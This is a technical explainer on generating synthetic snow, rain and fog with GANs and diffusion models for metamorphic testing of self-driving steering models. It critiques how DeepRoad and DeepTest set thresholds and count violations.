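DeepRoad uses unpaired image translation, which learns from one collection of photographs of sunny roads and a separate collection of snowy ones. Pairs of photographs of the same road and cars in sunshine and in snow would be the best training data, but they hardly exist.

*Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation Networks* (Liu, Breuel and Kautz, 2017) explains why it is difficult to learn to turn sunny images into snowy ones from two unpaired collections. The collections show what each kind of road looks like, but infinitely many ways of matching sunny images to snowy ones fit the collections equally well. A network could produce convincing snowy roads while turning every left bend into a right bend, which would invalidate a steering test.

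Liu's team narrows the choice by assuming that a sunny image and its snowy counterpart share one latent code, a set of numbers that describes the scene apart from its weather. In their example, the code records "car in front, trees in back", and the weather determines only how green the trees look. They built the UNIT system on this assumption, and DeepRoad runs their original program.

UNIT consists of six neural networks. The encoders E1 and E2 turn sunny and snowy images into codes. The generators G1 and G2 turn codes into sunny and snowy images. The discriminators D1 and D2 give an image a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be a real sunny or a real snowy photograph. To make the snowy version of a sunny image x, DeepRoad encodes it with the sunny encoder and decodes it with the snowy generator:

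G2(E1(x))

In Liu's published design, the encoder halves the width and height of the image twice, so a frame of 320×240 pixels becomes a grid of 80×60 positions with 512 numbers at each. The code contains more than ten times as many numbers as the picture, so it is not a short summary of the scene. Each position corresponds to a small area of the picture, which helps explain why the road usually stays where it was.

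The two encoders also share the weights of their last layer, and the two generators share those of their first. Liu and colleagues point out that this sharing alone does not guarantee matching codes for matching scenes, so the encoders must learn to produce them during training.

### The three losses

Training adjusts the networks to improve a loss, a number that measures how far their outputs are from what the designers want. UNIT combines three kinds of loss, each with a sunny and a snowy version. In the formulas below, x1 is a sunny image, x2 is a snowy one, and "mean" is the average over the training images and the random noise.

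The reconstruction loss requires that an image survive being encoded and decoded. E1 turns x1 into a code, the program adds random noise to give z1, and G1 turns z1 back into a sunny image:

L_VAE1 = λ1·KL(q1(z1|x1) ‖ p(z)) − λ2·mean[log p_G1(x1|z1)]

VAE stands for variational autoencoder, an encoder and generator trained in this way. Liu's team chose a probability distribution for which minimizing the last term minimizes the absolute difference between the pixels of the original and the reconstruction. The KL term measures how far the distribution of noisy codes, q1, is from a standard bell curve centred on zero, p(z). In UNIT it equals half the sum of the squares of the numbers in E1(x1). Minimizing it keeps sunny and snowy codes in the same region, so that G2 can decode codes from E1.

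The adversarial loss makes the generated snow look like real snow:

L_GAN2 = λ0·mean[log D2(x2)] + λ0·mean[log(1 − D2(G2(z1)))]

Training adjusts D2 to raise this number, and E1 and G2 to lower it. Suppose D2 gives a real snowy frame a score of 0.9 and a generated one 0.2. Without the weight λ0, the sum is log 0.9 + log 0.8, or about −0.33. If the generator improves until its image scores 0.6, the sum falls to log 0.9 + log 0.4, or about −1.02.

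The cycle-consistency loss sends an image to the other kind of weather and back. A sunny image that UNIT has turned snowy and then sunny again should match the original, so G1(E2(G2(E1(x1)))) should equal x1. If x12 is the synthetic snowy image and z2 is its noisy code, the loss is

L_CC1 = λ3·KL(q1(z1|x1) ‖ p(z)) + λ3·KL(q2(z2|x12) ‖ p(z)) − λ4·mean[log p_G1(x1|z2)]

The last term compares the returned image with the original pixel by pixel, and the KL terms keep both codes near zero.

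The complete training problem is to find

min over E1, E2, G1, G2, max over D1, D2 of L_VAE1 + L_VAE2 + L_GAN1 + L_GAN2 + L_CC1 + L_CC2

Training alternates between updating the discriminators for one step, with the other four networks fixed, and updating those four networks with the discriminators fixed. Liu's default weights are 10 for λ0, 0.1 for λ1 and λ3, and 100 for λ2 and λ4, so pixel errors count heavily.

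### CycleGAN and the limits of the cycle loss

Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, describe a simpler system, CycleGAN, which has no shared code. One generator, G, turns images of kind X into kind Y, and another, F, does the reverse. The loss is

L = L_GAN(G, D_Y) + L_GAN(F, D_X) + 10·L_cyc

L_cyc = mean|F(G(x)) − x| + mean|G(F(y)) − y|

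where the bars stand for the absolute difference summed over all pixels.

Liu and colleagues tested the cycle loss and the shared code on satellite photographs and street maps, which come in matching pairs, so a program can check every pixel. With the cycle loss alone, which makes UNIT equivalent to CycleGAN, 56.9% of the pixels were correct. With the shared code alone, 56.8% were correct, and with both, 60.0% were. Nobody can calculate this accuracy for DeepRoad's snow images, because no real photograph shows the same moment with snow.

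A cycle loss also does not guarantee that the translated image shows the right scene. If a network mirrored every road when translating an image and mirrored it again when translating it back, it would return a perfect copy of the original. When Zhu's team trained CycleGAN to label photographs, it made a similar error, sometimes swapping the labels for trees and buildings.

CycleGAN changes colour and texture well but rarely succeeds in changing shape. When Zhu's team tried to turn dogs into cats, the pictures hardly changed. This is partly an advantage for steering tests, since the road must not move, but it also makes CycleGAN unlikely to produce a snowdrift that narrows the lane. The network also fails on things missing from its training images. When turning horses into zebras, it mishandled a person on horseback because none of those images showed a rider. A snow generator trained on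 images without cyclists may likewise distort a cyclist.

### DeepRoad's two YouTube videos

DeepRoad's sunny images come from the Udacity recordings. For the weather, Zhang's team took 1,000 frames of heavy snow from a video lasting 28 minutes 55 seconds and 1,000 frames of hard rain from one lasting 69 minutes 3 seconds. To get more variety, they considered only videos longer than 20 minutes and skipped neighbouring frames that looked alike. They then removed rain frames with moving wipers by hand, because the wipers could have spoiled the generated images. Finally, they cropped and resized everything to 320×240 pixels.

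Zhang and colleagues give the titles of the videos in an earlier version of the paper. One video shows a drive in Greenville, North Carolina, at 7 a.m. on 4 January 2018. The other is "Rain on a car roof - 1 hour - asmr", a type of video people play for its relaxing sound.

With one video per condition, the GAN cannot separate the weather from whatever else the video's frames share. The discriminator D2 gives higher scores to images with any feature typical of the snowy frames, whether it comes from the snow, the camera, the town or the time of day. Zhang and colleagues note with approval that one of their snowy images has a dark sky and light on the road in front of the car. At 7 a.m. in early January the sun is barely up, so the darkness and the headlights may come from the time of day. If a steering model fails on that image, the tester cannot tell whether snow or darkness caused the failure.

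Zhu's team observed the same kind of drift in their network, which often turned daytime paintings into photographs that looked as if they were taken at sunset. Neither the adversarial loss nor the cycle loss penalizes this change. They reduced the problem by adding a loss that penalizes a generator for altering images that are already of the target kind. This loss would probably not have fixed the problem in DeepRoad, because if most of the snowy frames are dark, D2 would still classify a bright snowy scene as fake.

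The variety of frames matters more than their number. Zhu and colleagues got attractive results from only 854 winter photographs of Yosemite National Park. Liu's team had 6,044 snowy images and 28,915 rainy ones from driving videos recorded on different days and in different cities. Using images from many places makes the network less likely to learn features of one road as if they were part of the weather.

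Removing the wiper frames also makes DeepRoad's rain less realistic. Drivers use their wipers in hard rain, so a camera behind the windscreen sees a dark bar sweep across the road every second or so, which DeepRoad's rain images never show. The small image size removes detail too. A 320×240 image has a quarter of the pixels of a 640×480 one, and distant lane markings are among the first things to disappear. The seed images were resized in the same way, so the comparison within each pair is fair.

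DeepRoad cannot vary the severity of its weather, so its snow is only as heavy as the snow in the video it learned from. Liu and colleagues list this lack of variety among UNIT's limitations, since the system learns a single style of output for each kind of weather, along with training that can be unstable. Later work has tried to provide more control. In 2021, Pan and colleagues combined CycleGAN with a method for setting the level of fog, and the testing tool TACTICS uses MUNIT, a successor to UNIT that can produce many versions of one scene.

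Finally, DeepRoad translates each frame separately, so the texture of the snow may change from one frame to the next. Autumn, which steers by the apparent motion between frames, would then detect motion that never happened. Autumn was the least consistent of the three models that Zhang's team tested. They suspect that its lack of memory is the cause, but their experiment does not rule out flickering snow.

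### Missing cars and judgements by eye

UNIT's losses help explain why trees or cars may go missing, as Zhang and colleagues warn. A distant car 20 pixels wide and 15 high covers 300 of the 76,800 pixels in a frame, or 0.4%. Because the cycle loss adds up errors over the whole image, losing that car raises it only slightly. If the snowy video shows an almost empty road, removing the car can even lower the adversarial loss. A missing tree rarely affects the correct steering angle, but a missing car can, and it makes the recorded answer wrong for a model that draws boxes around cars.

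DeepRoad also admits that it has no good standard for realism. It rejects the Inception Score, which rates generated images by running them through an image classifier, because other researchers had found it a poor guide for comparing generators. Instead, it prints sample images next to frames from YouTube and lets readers judge. It claims that its scenes "can hardly be distinguished from genuine ones" but reports no experiment to measure this.

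Like its claims about its own images, DeepRoad's criticism of DeepTest rests largely on visual inspection. It says that a few of DeepTest's published pictures "appear to be unrealistic". Its complaint about the fog is stronger because physics supports it. DeepRoad's snow has no comparable support. The people who built the generator compared its snow with the snow in one video and found that the two looked alike.

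### Three ways to edit a scene with diffusion

To train a diffusion model, a program adds more and more noise to photographs, which *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025) likens to ink spreading through water, and the network learns to remove the noise step by step. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and repeats the removal, usually guided by a text prompt. Companies and research groups have already trained such models on huge collections of captioned pictures, so a tester can request a picture of a dust storm without having any photographs of one.

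*Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024), presented at a software engineering conference in 2025, compared three ways of doing this on seed images from a driving simulator. All three methods used 30 steps of noise removal. More steps took longer without clearly improving the images.

Instruction editing takes the image and a command such as "change season to autumn". The team used a public model called InstructPix2Pix, which estimates the noise three times at every step and combines the estimates:

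e = e0 + sI·(eI − e0) + sT·(eIT − eI)

Here e0 is the estimate without any guidance, eI is the estimate given the seed image, and eIT is the estimate given both the image and the command. The tester chooses the image guidance sI and the text guidance sT. With sT = 10, the command's effect on each estimate is ten times as large as with sT = 1.

Inpainting repaints everything in an image except the road. The simulator supplies a mask that marks exactly which pixels are road, and Stable Diffusion fills in the rest from a text prompt. Because the road pixels do not change, the road keeps its shape, but inpainting also cannot cover it with sand or make it darker at night. The method can therefore test whether a new background causes the steering model to make errors, but not whether the model can still detect faded lane markings. Recorded images do not come with a simulator's mask, so a tester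 would have to rely on a segmentation model and accept its errors.

Inpainting with refinement corrects the visible mismatch between the old road and the new background. The program adds some noise to the whole inpainted picture, then removes it with ControlNet, an addition to Stable Diffusion that accepts a drawing as a guide. Here the drawing is an edge map, made of lines marking where the brightness of the seed image changes sharply. The lines keep the road roughly in place while its colours adapt to the scene. They also include the outlines of sharp shadows, so traces of sunlight may remain in an overcast image.

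| Method | Setting | Value used | Effect of raising it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | Image guidance | 2 | Keeps more of the seed image, but the edit may hardly show |
| Instruction editing | Text guidance | 10 | Strengthens the edit, but the road may change shape |
| Inpainting | Text guidance | 10 | Makes the new background follow the prompt more closely |
| Refinement | Noise added | 50% | Changes the picture more, at greater risk to the road |
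| Refinement | Edge guidance | Not stated | Holds the road in place, at the cost of variety and realism |

None of these settings measures the weather. Doubling the text guidance for "foggy" does not halve the visibility.

Baresi's team listed 52 conditions, including fog, smoke, night, seasons and the look of particular cities. They left out snow and rain, the only two conditions in DeepRoad, because a slippery road may require a different steering angle.

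### Distilling diffusion into a faster network

A camera running at 20 frames per second leaves 50 milliseconds for each image. On a powerful desktop graphics card, the diffusion models took between 895 and 2,173 milliseconds to generate one small image of 320×160 pixels. Baresi and colleagues could pause the simulator while the model generated each image, but this made a test run three to five times as long.

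Pausing does not stop the flicker, because each picture starts from fresh random noise and two consecutive frames can look drastically different. A house beside the road may turn into a tree a moment later. The steering model might then react to the change, and the tester would record a failure that could not happen on a real drive.

Baresi's team solved both problems with knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one. For each condition and method, they made 2,000 pairs of simulator and diffusion images and trained a CycleGAN on them for 10 epochs, or passes through the data. They kept the version whose pictures were statistically closest to the diffusion model's. The CycleGAN makes a picture in a single pass instead of 30 diffusion steps. It also applies one learned style to every image, so similar frames tend to give similar pictures.

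| Method | Time per image | Test run of 2,000 simulation steps |
|---|---|---|
| No alteration | None | 15.7 minutes |
| Instruction editing | 895 ms | 76.9 minutes |
| Inpainting | 1,245 ms | 53.2 minutes |
| Inpainting with refinement | 2,173 ms | 74.1 minutes |
| Distilled CycleGAN | 12 ms | 16.0 minutes |

Instruction editing is the fastest diffusion method per image but had the longest test run, because an automatic check rejected about 48% of its images and the program had to make new ones. The check rejected 12% of the refined images and under 1% of the inpainted ones.

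Distillation requires computing time up front. Training 36 of these networks took more than 150 hours of graphics-card time, or about four hours each, and making 2,000 refined pictures takes well over an hour. Each distilled run saves about 58 minutes compared with refinement, so distillation saves time overall only after roughly six runs in the same condition. For testing fifty conditions once each, using the diffusion model directly would be faster.

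The distilled CycleGAN also loses inpainting's main guarantee, that the road stays unchanged. It repaints the whole image, without the mask that protected the road in Stable Diffusion. Baresi and colleagues therefore check each generated image before giving it to the steering model.

The method also works with several cameras. In the more detailed simulator CARLA, the team altered three 800×600-pixel views at every step. The diffusion models took 3.4 to 11.4 seconds to alter all three, while the distilled network took 82 milliseconds. All three views went through the same network, so they had the same style. The car's laser scanner still received clear-weather data, although real fog or dust would disturb a laser too.

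### Consistent weather over time and across cameras

A network that processes each image separately can keep the style of the weather consistent, but not its details. A puddle should stay in one place as the car approaches it, and a cloud that spans two cameras' views should line up where they meet.

The simplest way to keep the weather consistent across cameras is to give every camera the same instructions. *CLAP* (2026), which presents a method for adapting driving models to particular places, edited recordings from 42 stretches of road to show rain. It used one preset for all four cameras at each moment, allowed the image editor to change only the weather, lighting and sky, and kept the car's recorded position. The shared preset prevents one camera from showing rain while another shows sunshine, but it doesn't ensure that two overlapping views show the same puddle.

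Video diffusion models remove the noise from many frames together. Their layers pass information between frames, and in multi-camera versions between views, so the network can match a wet patch in one image with the same patch in another. Some of these generators are world models, which use earlier images and the car's movements to predict what the cameras will see next. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues report in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that GAIA-1 (2023) generates realistic driving video from text or sensor data. Its successor, GAIA-2 (2025), generates several camera views at once. Zhou and colleagues also describe Genesis (2025), which derives both video and laser-scanner data from a shared latent space, much as UNIT derives sunny and snowy images from one code. Generating both could fill the gap in Baresi's CARLA tests. Early results suggest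 that the two kinds of data agree, but Zhou's team cautions that broader validation is still under way.

Metamorphic testing needs the same drive in two kinds of weather, which a generator can supply by altering a recording. A world model that invents a snowy drive from a text prompt produces no sunny version of that drive, so the tester has nothing to compare the steering angles with. To address this, *RealWeather* (2026) uses driving world models to change the weather in a scene while staying faithful to its content.

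Other researchers place the weather in a three-dimensional model of the scene. WeatherEdit, by Qian and colleagues, uses a 4D Gaussian field, a cloud of soft blobs that move through space over time. When the images for every camera are generated from the same cloud, the snowflakes appear in the right places in each image. *AutoWeather4D* (2026) converts driving videos by editing a G-buffer, a set of images in which graphics programs record properties such as the distance and slope of the surface at each pixel. This lets a program thicken fog with distance and put snow on surfaces that face upwards. These methods restore some of the physical control that was lost in DeepRoad, but they depend on an accurate reconstruction of the scene, and any error in the reconstruction also misplaces the weather.

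A world model can produce steady pictures and still be an unreliable simulator. Baresi and colleagues argue that such models learn physics from recordings, which contain hardly any collisions or cars leaving the road, so a model may show a crash wrongly or not at all. They prefer to let an ordinary simulator calculate the car's movements and use a generator only for the pictures. The computing power required is another obstacle, which Song and colleagues list among the common limitations of generative AI in this field.

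### Choosing between formulas, GANs and diffusion

The times in the table come from different computers and image sizes, so only the large differences mean much. The time for formulas comes from the speed of Müller's blurring program.

| | Formula | GAN trained on photographs | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over severity | Exact, in physical units for the better fog and rain formulas | Fixed by the training photographs, unless the designers add a control | Prompts and guidance settings, with no physical unit |
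| Data needed | None for training, but distances for realistic fog | About 1,000 or more images of each condition | None from the tester; 2,000 generated pairs per condition for distillation |
| Time per image | About 7 ms for blur | About 12 ms for a distilled CycleGAN | 895 to 2,173 ms |
| Typical defects | Dry roads in the rain, leftover shadows, no spray | Missing objects, a change in the time of day, flicker | Altered roads, invented objects, large changes between frames |

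Testers can also use the methods in sequence. With a diffusion model, they can try many conditions quickly by typing new prompts. But if a steering model fails in "dense fog", they don't know how dense the fog was. They can then add fog to the same seed image by formula and lower the visibility in steps until the steering model fails again, which gives a visibility limit in metres. If it never fails, something else that the diffusion model changed may have caused the first failure.

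## Deciding whether the model has failed a test

Requiring the same steering angle for a seed image and its altered copy would produce a violation on almost every test, because nearly any change to the pixels changes the output slightly. Zhang and colleagues call strict equality too strong to be practical, since a small change in angle may still be safe. Tests of object detection have the same problem. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025), which tests cars that share sensor data, warns that strict equality causes many false alarms when detections shift slightly.

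### The two formulas

DeepRoad compares the model with itself. If M(i) is the angle for seed image i, and T(i) is the altered image, the test is a violation when

|M(i) − M(T(i))| > ε

Zhang's team tried bounds (ε) of 10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees.

DeepTest compares the model with the human driver. A test passes when

(h − m)² ≤ λ · MSE

where h is the angle the driver applied in the seed image and m is the model's angle for the altered image. MSE is the mean squared error, the average of the model's squared errors on the seed images. The tester chooses λ. Tian and colleagues describe it as a trade-off, because a small λ causes false alarms and a large one misses real failures.

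The two formulas can disagree about the same test. In these invented examples, both allow a difference of 5 degrees:

| Driver | Model on seed image | Model on altered image | DeepRoad | DeepTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1° | 9° | Violation | Violation |
| 0° | 8° | 9° | Pass | Violation |
| 0° | −4° | 4° | Violation | Pass |

In the second row, the model was already wrong in sunshine, so DeepTest reports a failure that the weather hardly affected. In the third, the weather changes the model's steering angle by 8 degrees, but DeepTest reports no failure because both angles are close enough to the driver's. DeepTest's formula is an accuracy check that reuses the seed image's label, since it ignores the model's prediction for that particular seed image. It therefore needs a recorded human angle for every frame, while DeepRoad's formula works on any video.

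### How much error DeepTest allows

DeepTest reports a mean squared error of 0.06 for Chauffeur, with steering angles on a scale from −1 to 1. Its main results use λ = 5, which allows a squared error of up to 5 × 0.06 = 0.30. The square root is 0.55, or 13.7 degrees if 1 means 25 degrees, so a model could steer 13 degrees off on a straight road and still pass.

But the 0.06 is almost certainly a root-mean-square error. In the code Tian and colleagues published, the function that calculates this score takes a square root at the end, and the program prints the result as "mse". The true mean squared error is therefore 0.06² = 0.0036. With λ = 5, the largest allowed error is √0.018 = 0.134, or 3.4 degrees. It is unknown which value the pass/fail check used, because the folder for that check is missing from the published code.

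The code also supports the view that the disputed units are radians at the steering wheel, because it copies the steering-wheel angle from the car's log without dividing by 25. The table converts these values to front-wheel angles using the ratio of 14.4 to 1 that *A Declarative Metamorphic Testing Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) adopted for similar data.

| What 0.06 means | Tolerance in logged units | If 1 means 25° at the front wheels | If the log is in radians at the steering wheel |
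|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.55 | 13.7° | 31° at the steering wheel, 2.2° at the front wheels |
| Root-mean-square error | 0.13 | 3.4° | 7.7° at the steering wheel, 0.5° at the front wheels |

The strictest and loosest readings differ by a factor of about 26. A simple calculation shows what this means on the road. If a car's axles are L metres apart and its front wheels point δ degrees away from the correct angle, then after t seconds at speed v the car is off course by roughly

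v² · t² · tan δ / (2L)

For a car with a wheelbase of 2.8 m, a steering error of 0.5 degrees held for one second moves the car 0.6 m sideways at 72 km/h. An error of 3.4 degrees moves it about 4 m, which is more than the width of a lane, but at 29 km/h it moves the car only 0.7 m. Any fixed bound in degrees is therefore too lax on a fast road or too strict in town. Neither DeepTest nor DeepRoad adjusts for speed, although the Udacity log records it.

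DeepTest's tolerance also grows with the model's error. The largest allowed error is √λ times the model's root-mean-square error on the seed images. Tian's team measured a root-mean-square error of 0.05 for Rambo and 0.10 for Epoch, so Epoch can be twice as far off before it fails. DeepTest's failure counts are therefore a poor way to rank models, since the less accurate model is tested less strictly.

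### The filter for simple transformations

For simple transformations such as rotation and brightness, DeepTest adds a second condition. It counts violations only for settings that satisfy

|MSE(altered) − MSE(seed)| ≤ ε

Here MSE(altered) is the average over all images altered with one setting, such as a 6-degree rotation, and ε is unrelated to DeepRoad's bound. The filter exists because a large rotation may change the correct steering angle, so a high average error could mean that the labels are wrong rather than the model.

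The filter gives the same result under either explanation. Suppose that brightening the image by 80 makes a model steer badly on almost every frame. The average error rises sharply, so DeepTest discards the setting and reports no brightness failures, even though brightening the image does not move the road. It would have kept the setting if the model had failed on only a few frames.

Tian and colleagues do not apply the filter to images that combine several transformations, or to fog and rain, which they expect to leave the correct angle unchanged. It is unclear whether fog would have passed. Epoch's reported error was 0.10 on the original images and 0.18 in fog. If these are mean squared errors, the difference of 0.08 exceeds every ε the team tried. If they are root-mean-square errors, the squares differ by only 0.022, and fog would pass at the team's usual ε of 0.03.

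### DeepTest's 6,339 violations

With λ = 5 and ε = 0.03, DeepTest reported 6,339 violations. "Guided search" in the table refers to images that combine transformations.

| | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple transformations | 152 | 129 | 49 | 330 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 | 741 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 | 4,448 |
| Guided search | 89 | 65 | 666 | 820 |
| Total | 1,092 | 393 | 4,854 | 6,339 |

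(The text of the paper swaps the totals for fog and rain, but both of its tables agree with the figures here.)

Rambo in fog accounts for 65% of all the violations, and without it the total would be 2,227. Rambo may do badly in fog because fog lowers contrast, which shrinks the differences between frames that Rambo uses to steer. If the smoke-like fog layer varies from frame to frame, it also adds false movement. Tian and colleagues do not state how many fog images they ran, so readers cannot convert the counts into failure rates.

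The totals depend heavily on λ:

| λ | Simple transformations (ε = 0.03) | Fog | Rain | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 1,148 |
| 3 | 2,414 | 5,452 | 1,483 | 930 |
| 5 | 330 | 4,448 | 741 | 820 |
| 10 | 3 | 2,801 | 63 | 597 |

Raising λ from 1 to 10 makes the allowed error about three times as large. Rain violations then fall by 99% but fog violations by only 69%, so many of the errors in fog must be large. For simple transformations, a tester can get almost any number of violations by choosing λ. The published table also contains an impossible value. With ε = 0.05, simple violations rise from 3,376 at λ = 3 to 4,884 at λ = 4, although a looser limit cannot produce more violations. The fog count in the same row is also 4,884, which suggests a copying error.

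Tian's team checked the violations by hand and judged 130 of them, or 2%, to be false alarms because the model's steering was in fact safe. False alarms made up 8% of the violations from simple transformations, 6% from guided search, 3% from rain and under 1% from fog. These figures are probably too low. The team was judging its own tool, and it calls its inspection subjective and approximate. It also checked whether the steering was safe, not whether the pictures were realistic. If Zhang's team is right that DeepTest's fog looks wrong, many more of the 4,448 fog violations could be false alarms. The check also doesn't estimate how many real failures DeepTest missed.

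As further evidence, Tian and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.41 on violating images and 0.035 on their seed images. But this comparison is partly circular, because DeepTest selects violating images for their large errors.

### DeepRoad's counts and the Autumn puzzle

Zhang and colleagues report these numbers of violations:

| Weather | Model | 10° | 20° | 30° | 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
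| Snow | Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Snow | Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Snow | Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rain | Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain | Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rain | Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

The two test drives have 20,826 frames. If the counts cover all of them, Autumn failed on 56% of the snowy frames at the 10-degree bound, Chauffeur on 23% and Rwightman on 1.6%.

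Autumn's rain count is the same at every bound. If the table is right, the angle changed by more than 40 degrees on 5,279 frames and by between 10 and 40 degrees on none. Ordinary errors vary in size, as Chauffeur's do, so it is more likely that Autumn's output jumped to a fixed extreme value, perhaps because of a software fault, or that the table is wrong. The same four numbers appear in an earlier version of the paper, so they are not a last-minute typing error. Autumn's lack of memory, which Zhang's team suspects is the cause, might explain why it makes more errors but not why it makes no medium-sized ones. Its snow count falls by only 12% between the 10- and 40-degree bounds, so the same fault may affect those results too.

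Later work gives another reason to doubt that Autumn is so fragile. In *Diverse Sequential Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Luu and colleagues (2025) compared Autumn with Rambo and Chauffeur and found it the steadiest of the three when light rain became heavier. Autumn's violation rate was 10% for medium rain and 15% for heavy rain, while Rambo's was 35% and 52%. The comparison with DeepRoad is loose, because Liu's team started from light rain instead of sunshine and describes Autumn as having a recurrent network, which DeepRoad's version lacks. The formula they list for these rain tests also counts too little change in steering as a violation, although their text treats violations as inconsistent steering.

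It is also unclear whether DeepRoad's degrees refer to the front wheels or the steering wheel. The front wheels turn at most 25 degrees each way, so a 40-degree difference at the front wheels would require the model to steer hard left on one image and hard right on the other. Deng and colleagues interpret the figures as steering-wheel degrees and convert DeepRoad's 10 degrees to 1.39 at the front wheels, but the 14.4-to-1 ratio they use elsewhere in the same paper would give 0.7.

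Deng's team also compared three ways of adding rain to 942 street images: a formula like DeepTest's, a GAN like DeepRoad's and a newer GAN. Failure rates differed far more between steering models than between these methods. A model based on the image classifier VGG16 failed on 53%, 57% and 58% of the images respectively. Two other models, Epoch and one based on ResNet101, failed on at most 2.1% with any of the methods.

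### Thousands of violations, few faults

A violation count overstates the number of separate problems. At 20 frames per second, neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a model that misreads a foggy bend will usually misread it in dozens of consecutive frames. Chauffeur repeats errors further because it bases each steering angle on the last 100 frames, or five seconds of driving. Rambo's 4,112 fog violations would amount to about three and a half minutes of video and may all have one cause.

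Retraining gives some evidence that the failures share causes, because one remedy, adding bad weather to the training data, removed much of the error. When Tian's team retrained Epoch with two-thirds of the synthetic fog and rain images, the error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 on the remaining fog images and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. But the test images came from the same drive and the same filters as the training images, so the model may have learned only to handle DeepTest's synthetic fog.

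Other testers have dealt with repetition by counting different kinds of failure. *SBFT Tool Competition 2023 Cyber Physical Systems Track* (2023) describes a contest for tools that make simulated cars leave the road. The organizers reasoned that similar failures probably expose the same issue, so they scored each tool on how much its failures differed in features such as the sharpness of the bends and the variation in steering. A tester with still images could similarly count an unbroken run of bad frames as one event, then group the events by weather and type of road. The tester could also use these groups to decide where to test next. According to *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), testers seldom use violations to guide further testing and often treat the metamorphic check as a separate, final step.

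### When the correct output changes

Both formulas assume that the correct steering angle is the same for the altered image as for the seed image. Large rotations can break this assumption. DeepTest's filter does not cover guided search, which can rotate images by up to 30 degrees in the published code.

Snow is a harder case because it can hide the lane markings. On a road with two lanes in each direction, a careful driver who cannot see the markings may follow the tracks of earlier cars, which may not run down the middle of a lane. Several steering angles are then acceptable, and the one from the sunny recording is no more correct than the others. If the snow also hides the edge of the road, the safest response may be to stop.

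DeepRoad also includes a check that rejects images unlike the training data. Zhang and colleagues justify it by noting that lane markings disappear on a snow-covered road, where the system should advise the driver to take control. By that standard, a model trained only on sunny images should decline to steer when tested on a snowy one. But DeepRoad's testing formula requires the same steering angle as for the original image and cannot score a refusal.

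A car also needs to go slower in snow. Even if the correct path stays the same, a car that takes a snowy bend at its dry-road speed may slide off. The models in DeepTest and DeepRoad control only the steering, so they can pass every snow test while the car is going too fast.

### Rules that demand a change

One solution is to state how the output should change. Deng and colleagues let testers write rules in plain English, such as "If a pedestrian appears on the roadside, then the ego-vehicle should slow down." (The ego-vehicle is the car under test.) A language parser works out what to add to the image and turns the second half of the rule into a formula. If x1 is the predicted speed for the seed image and x2 the speed for the altered one, "slow down" becomes x1 > x2, and "slow down at least 30%" becomes

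(x1 − x2) / x1 ≥ 0.3

They trained versions of Epoch, VGG16 and ResNet101 to predict either speed or steering from A2D2, a collection of driving images recorded in 15 places and times. They used seven rules to produce 3,846 test images. The table gives the share that violated each rule.

| Change to the image | Expected response | Epoch | VGG16 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian at the roadside | Slow down | 55% | 9% | 13% |
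| Speed limit sign at the roadside | Slow down | 57% | 9% | 15% |
| Pedestrian at the roadside | Slow down by at least 30% | 98% | 96% | 96% |
| Pedestrian, then the pedestrian closer | Slow down, then slow down more | 71% | 34% | 22% |
| Lane lines removed | Same steering angle | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Buildings replaced with trees | Same steering angle | 1% | 42% | 0% |
| Day turned into night | Slow down | 93% | 29% | 24% |

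Epoch does very well on tests where the output should stay the same and badly on tests where it should change. A model that responds little to changes in the image would produce this pattern. The three models had similar average errors in predicting speed, so ordinary accuracy scores would not have revealed the difference. Using both kinds of rule makes it harder for an unresponsive model to pass.

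The rule with two pedestrian positions also catches cases where a model passes by luck. A model may predict a slightly lower speed for a reason unrelated to the pedestrian, but if it has detected the pedestrian, it should slow down further as the pedestrian gets closer. When the rule requires this, VGG16's violation rate rises from 9% to 34%.

These rules have thresholds too. A drop of 0.1 km/h satisfies "slow down" but would do little for a pedestrian. When Deng's team required a drop of at least 10%, ResNet101's violations rose from 13% to 89%. Every model broke the 30% rule more than 95% of the time, which suggests that the rule itself may be unreasonable, since drivers do not brake that hard for everyone on the pavement.

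Deng and colleagues asked drivers to judge VGG16's predictions on 345 image pairs. They recruited 64 people online, excluded those with less than a year's driving experience, and had the rest rate each prediction from 1 (unreasonable) to 7 (reasonable). For four of the six rules in the survey, the predictions that the tool had flagged as violations had a median rating of 6, so the drivers mostly disagreed with the tool. For the other two rules, the average ratings were about 5 (night) and 4 (replaced buildings), where 4 is neutral. Deng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the drivers regarded the violations as likely errors. The ratings do not support this, but they are also weak evidence against the rules, because the sample contained very few violations of some of them. For the pedestrian rules, only 5% of the rated pairs were violations, or about three pairs per rule.

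Liu and colleagues use finer comparisons. Their 75 relations include moving an added car from the centre of the picture to the left or right, which should shift the steering in a particular direction. Chauffeur violated these relations more often when the car was on the right (18%) than on the left (10%), a weakness that a single test with one added car would not reveal. But Chauffeur cannot brake, which is often the right response to a car ahead. Its violation rate also depends on the threshold. Averaged over all the relations, the rate was 37.8% at the strictest setting and 0.4% at the loosest.

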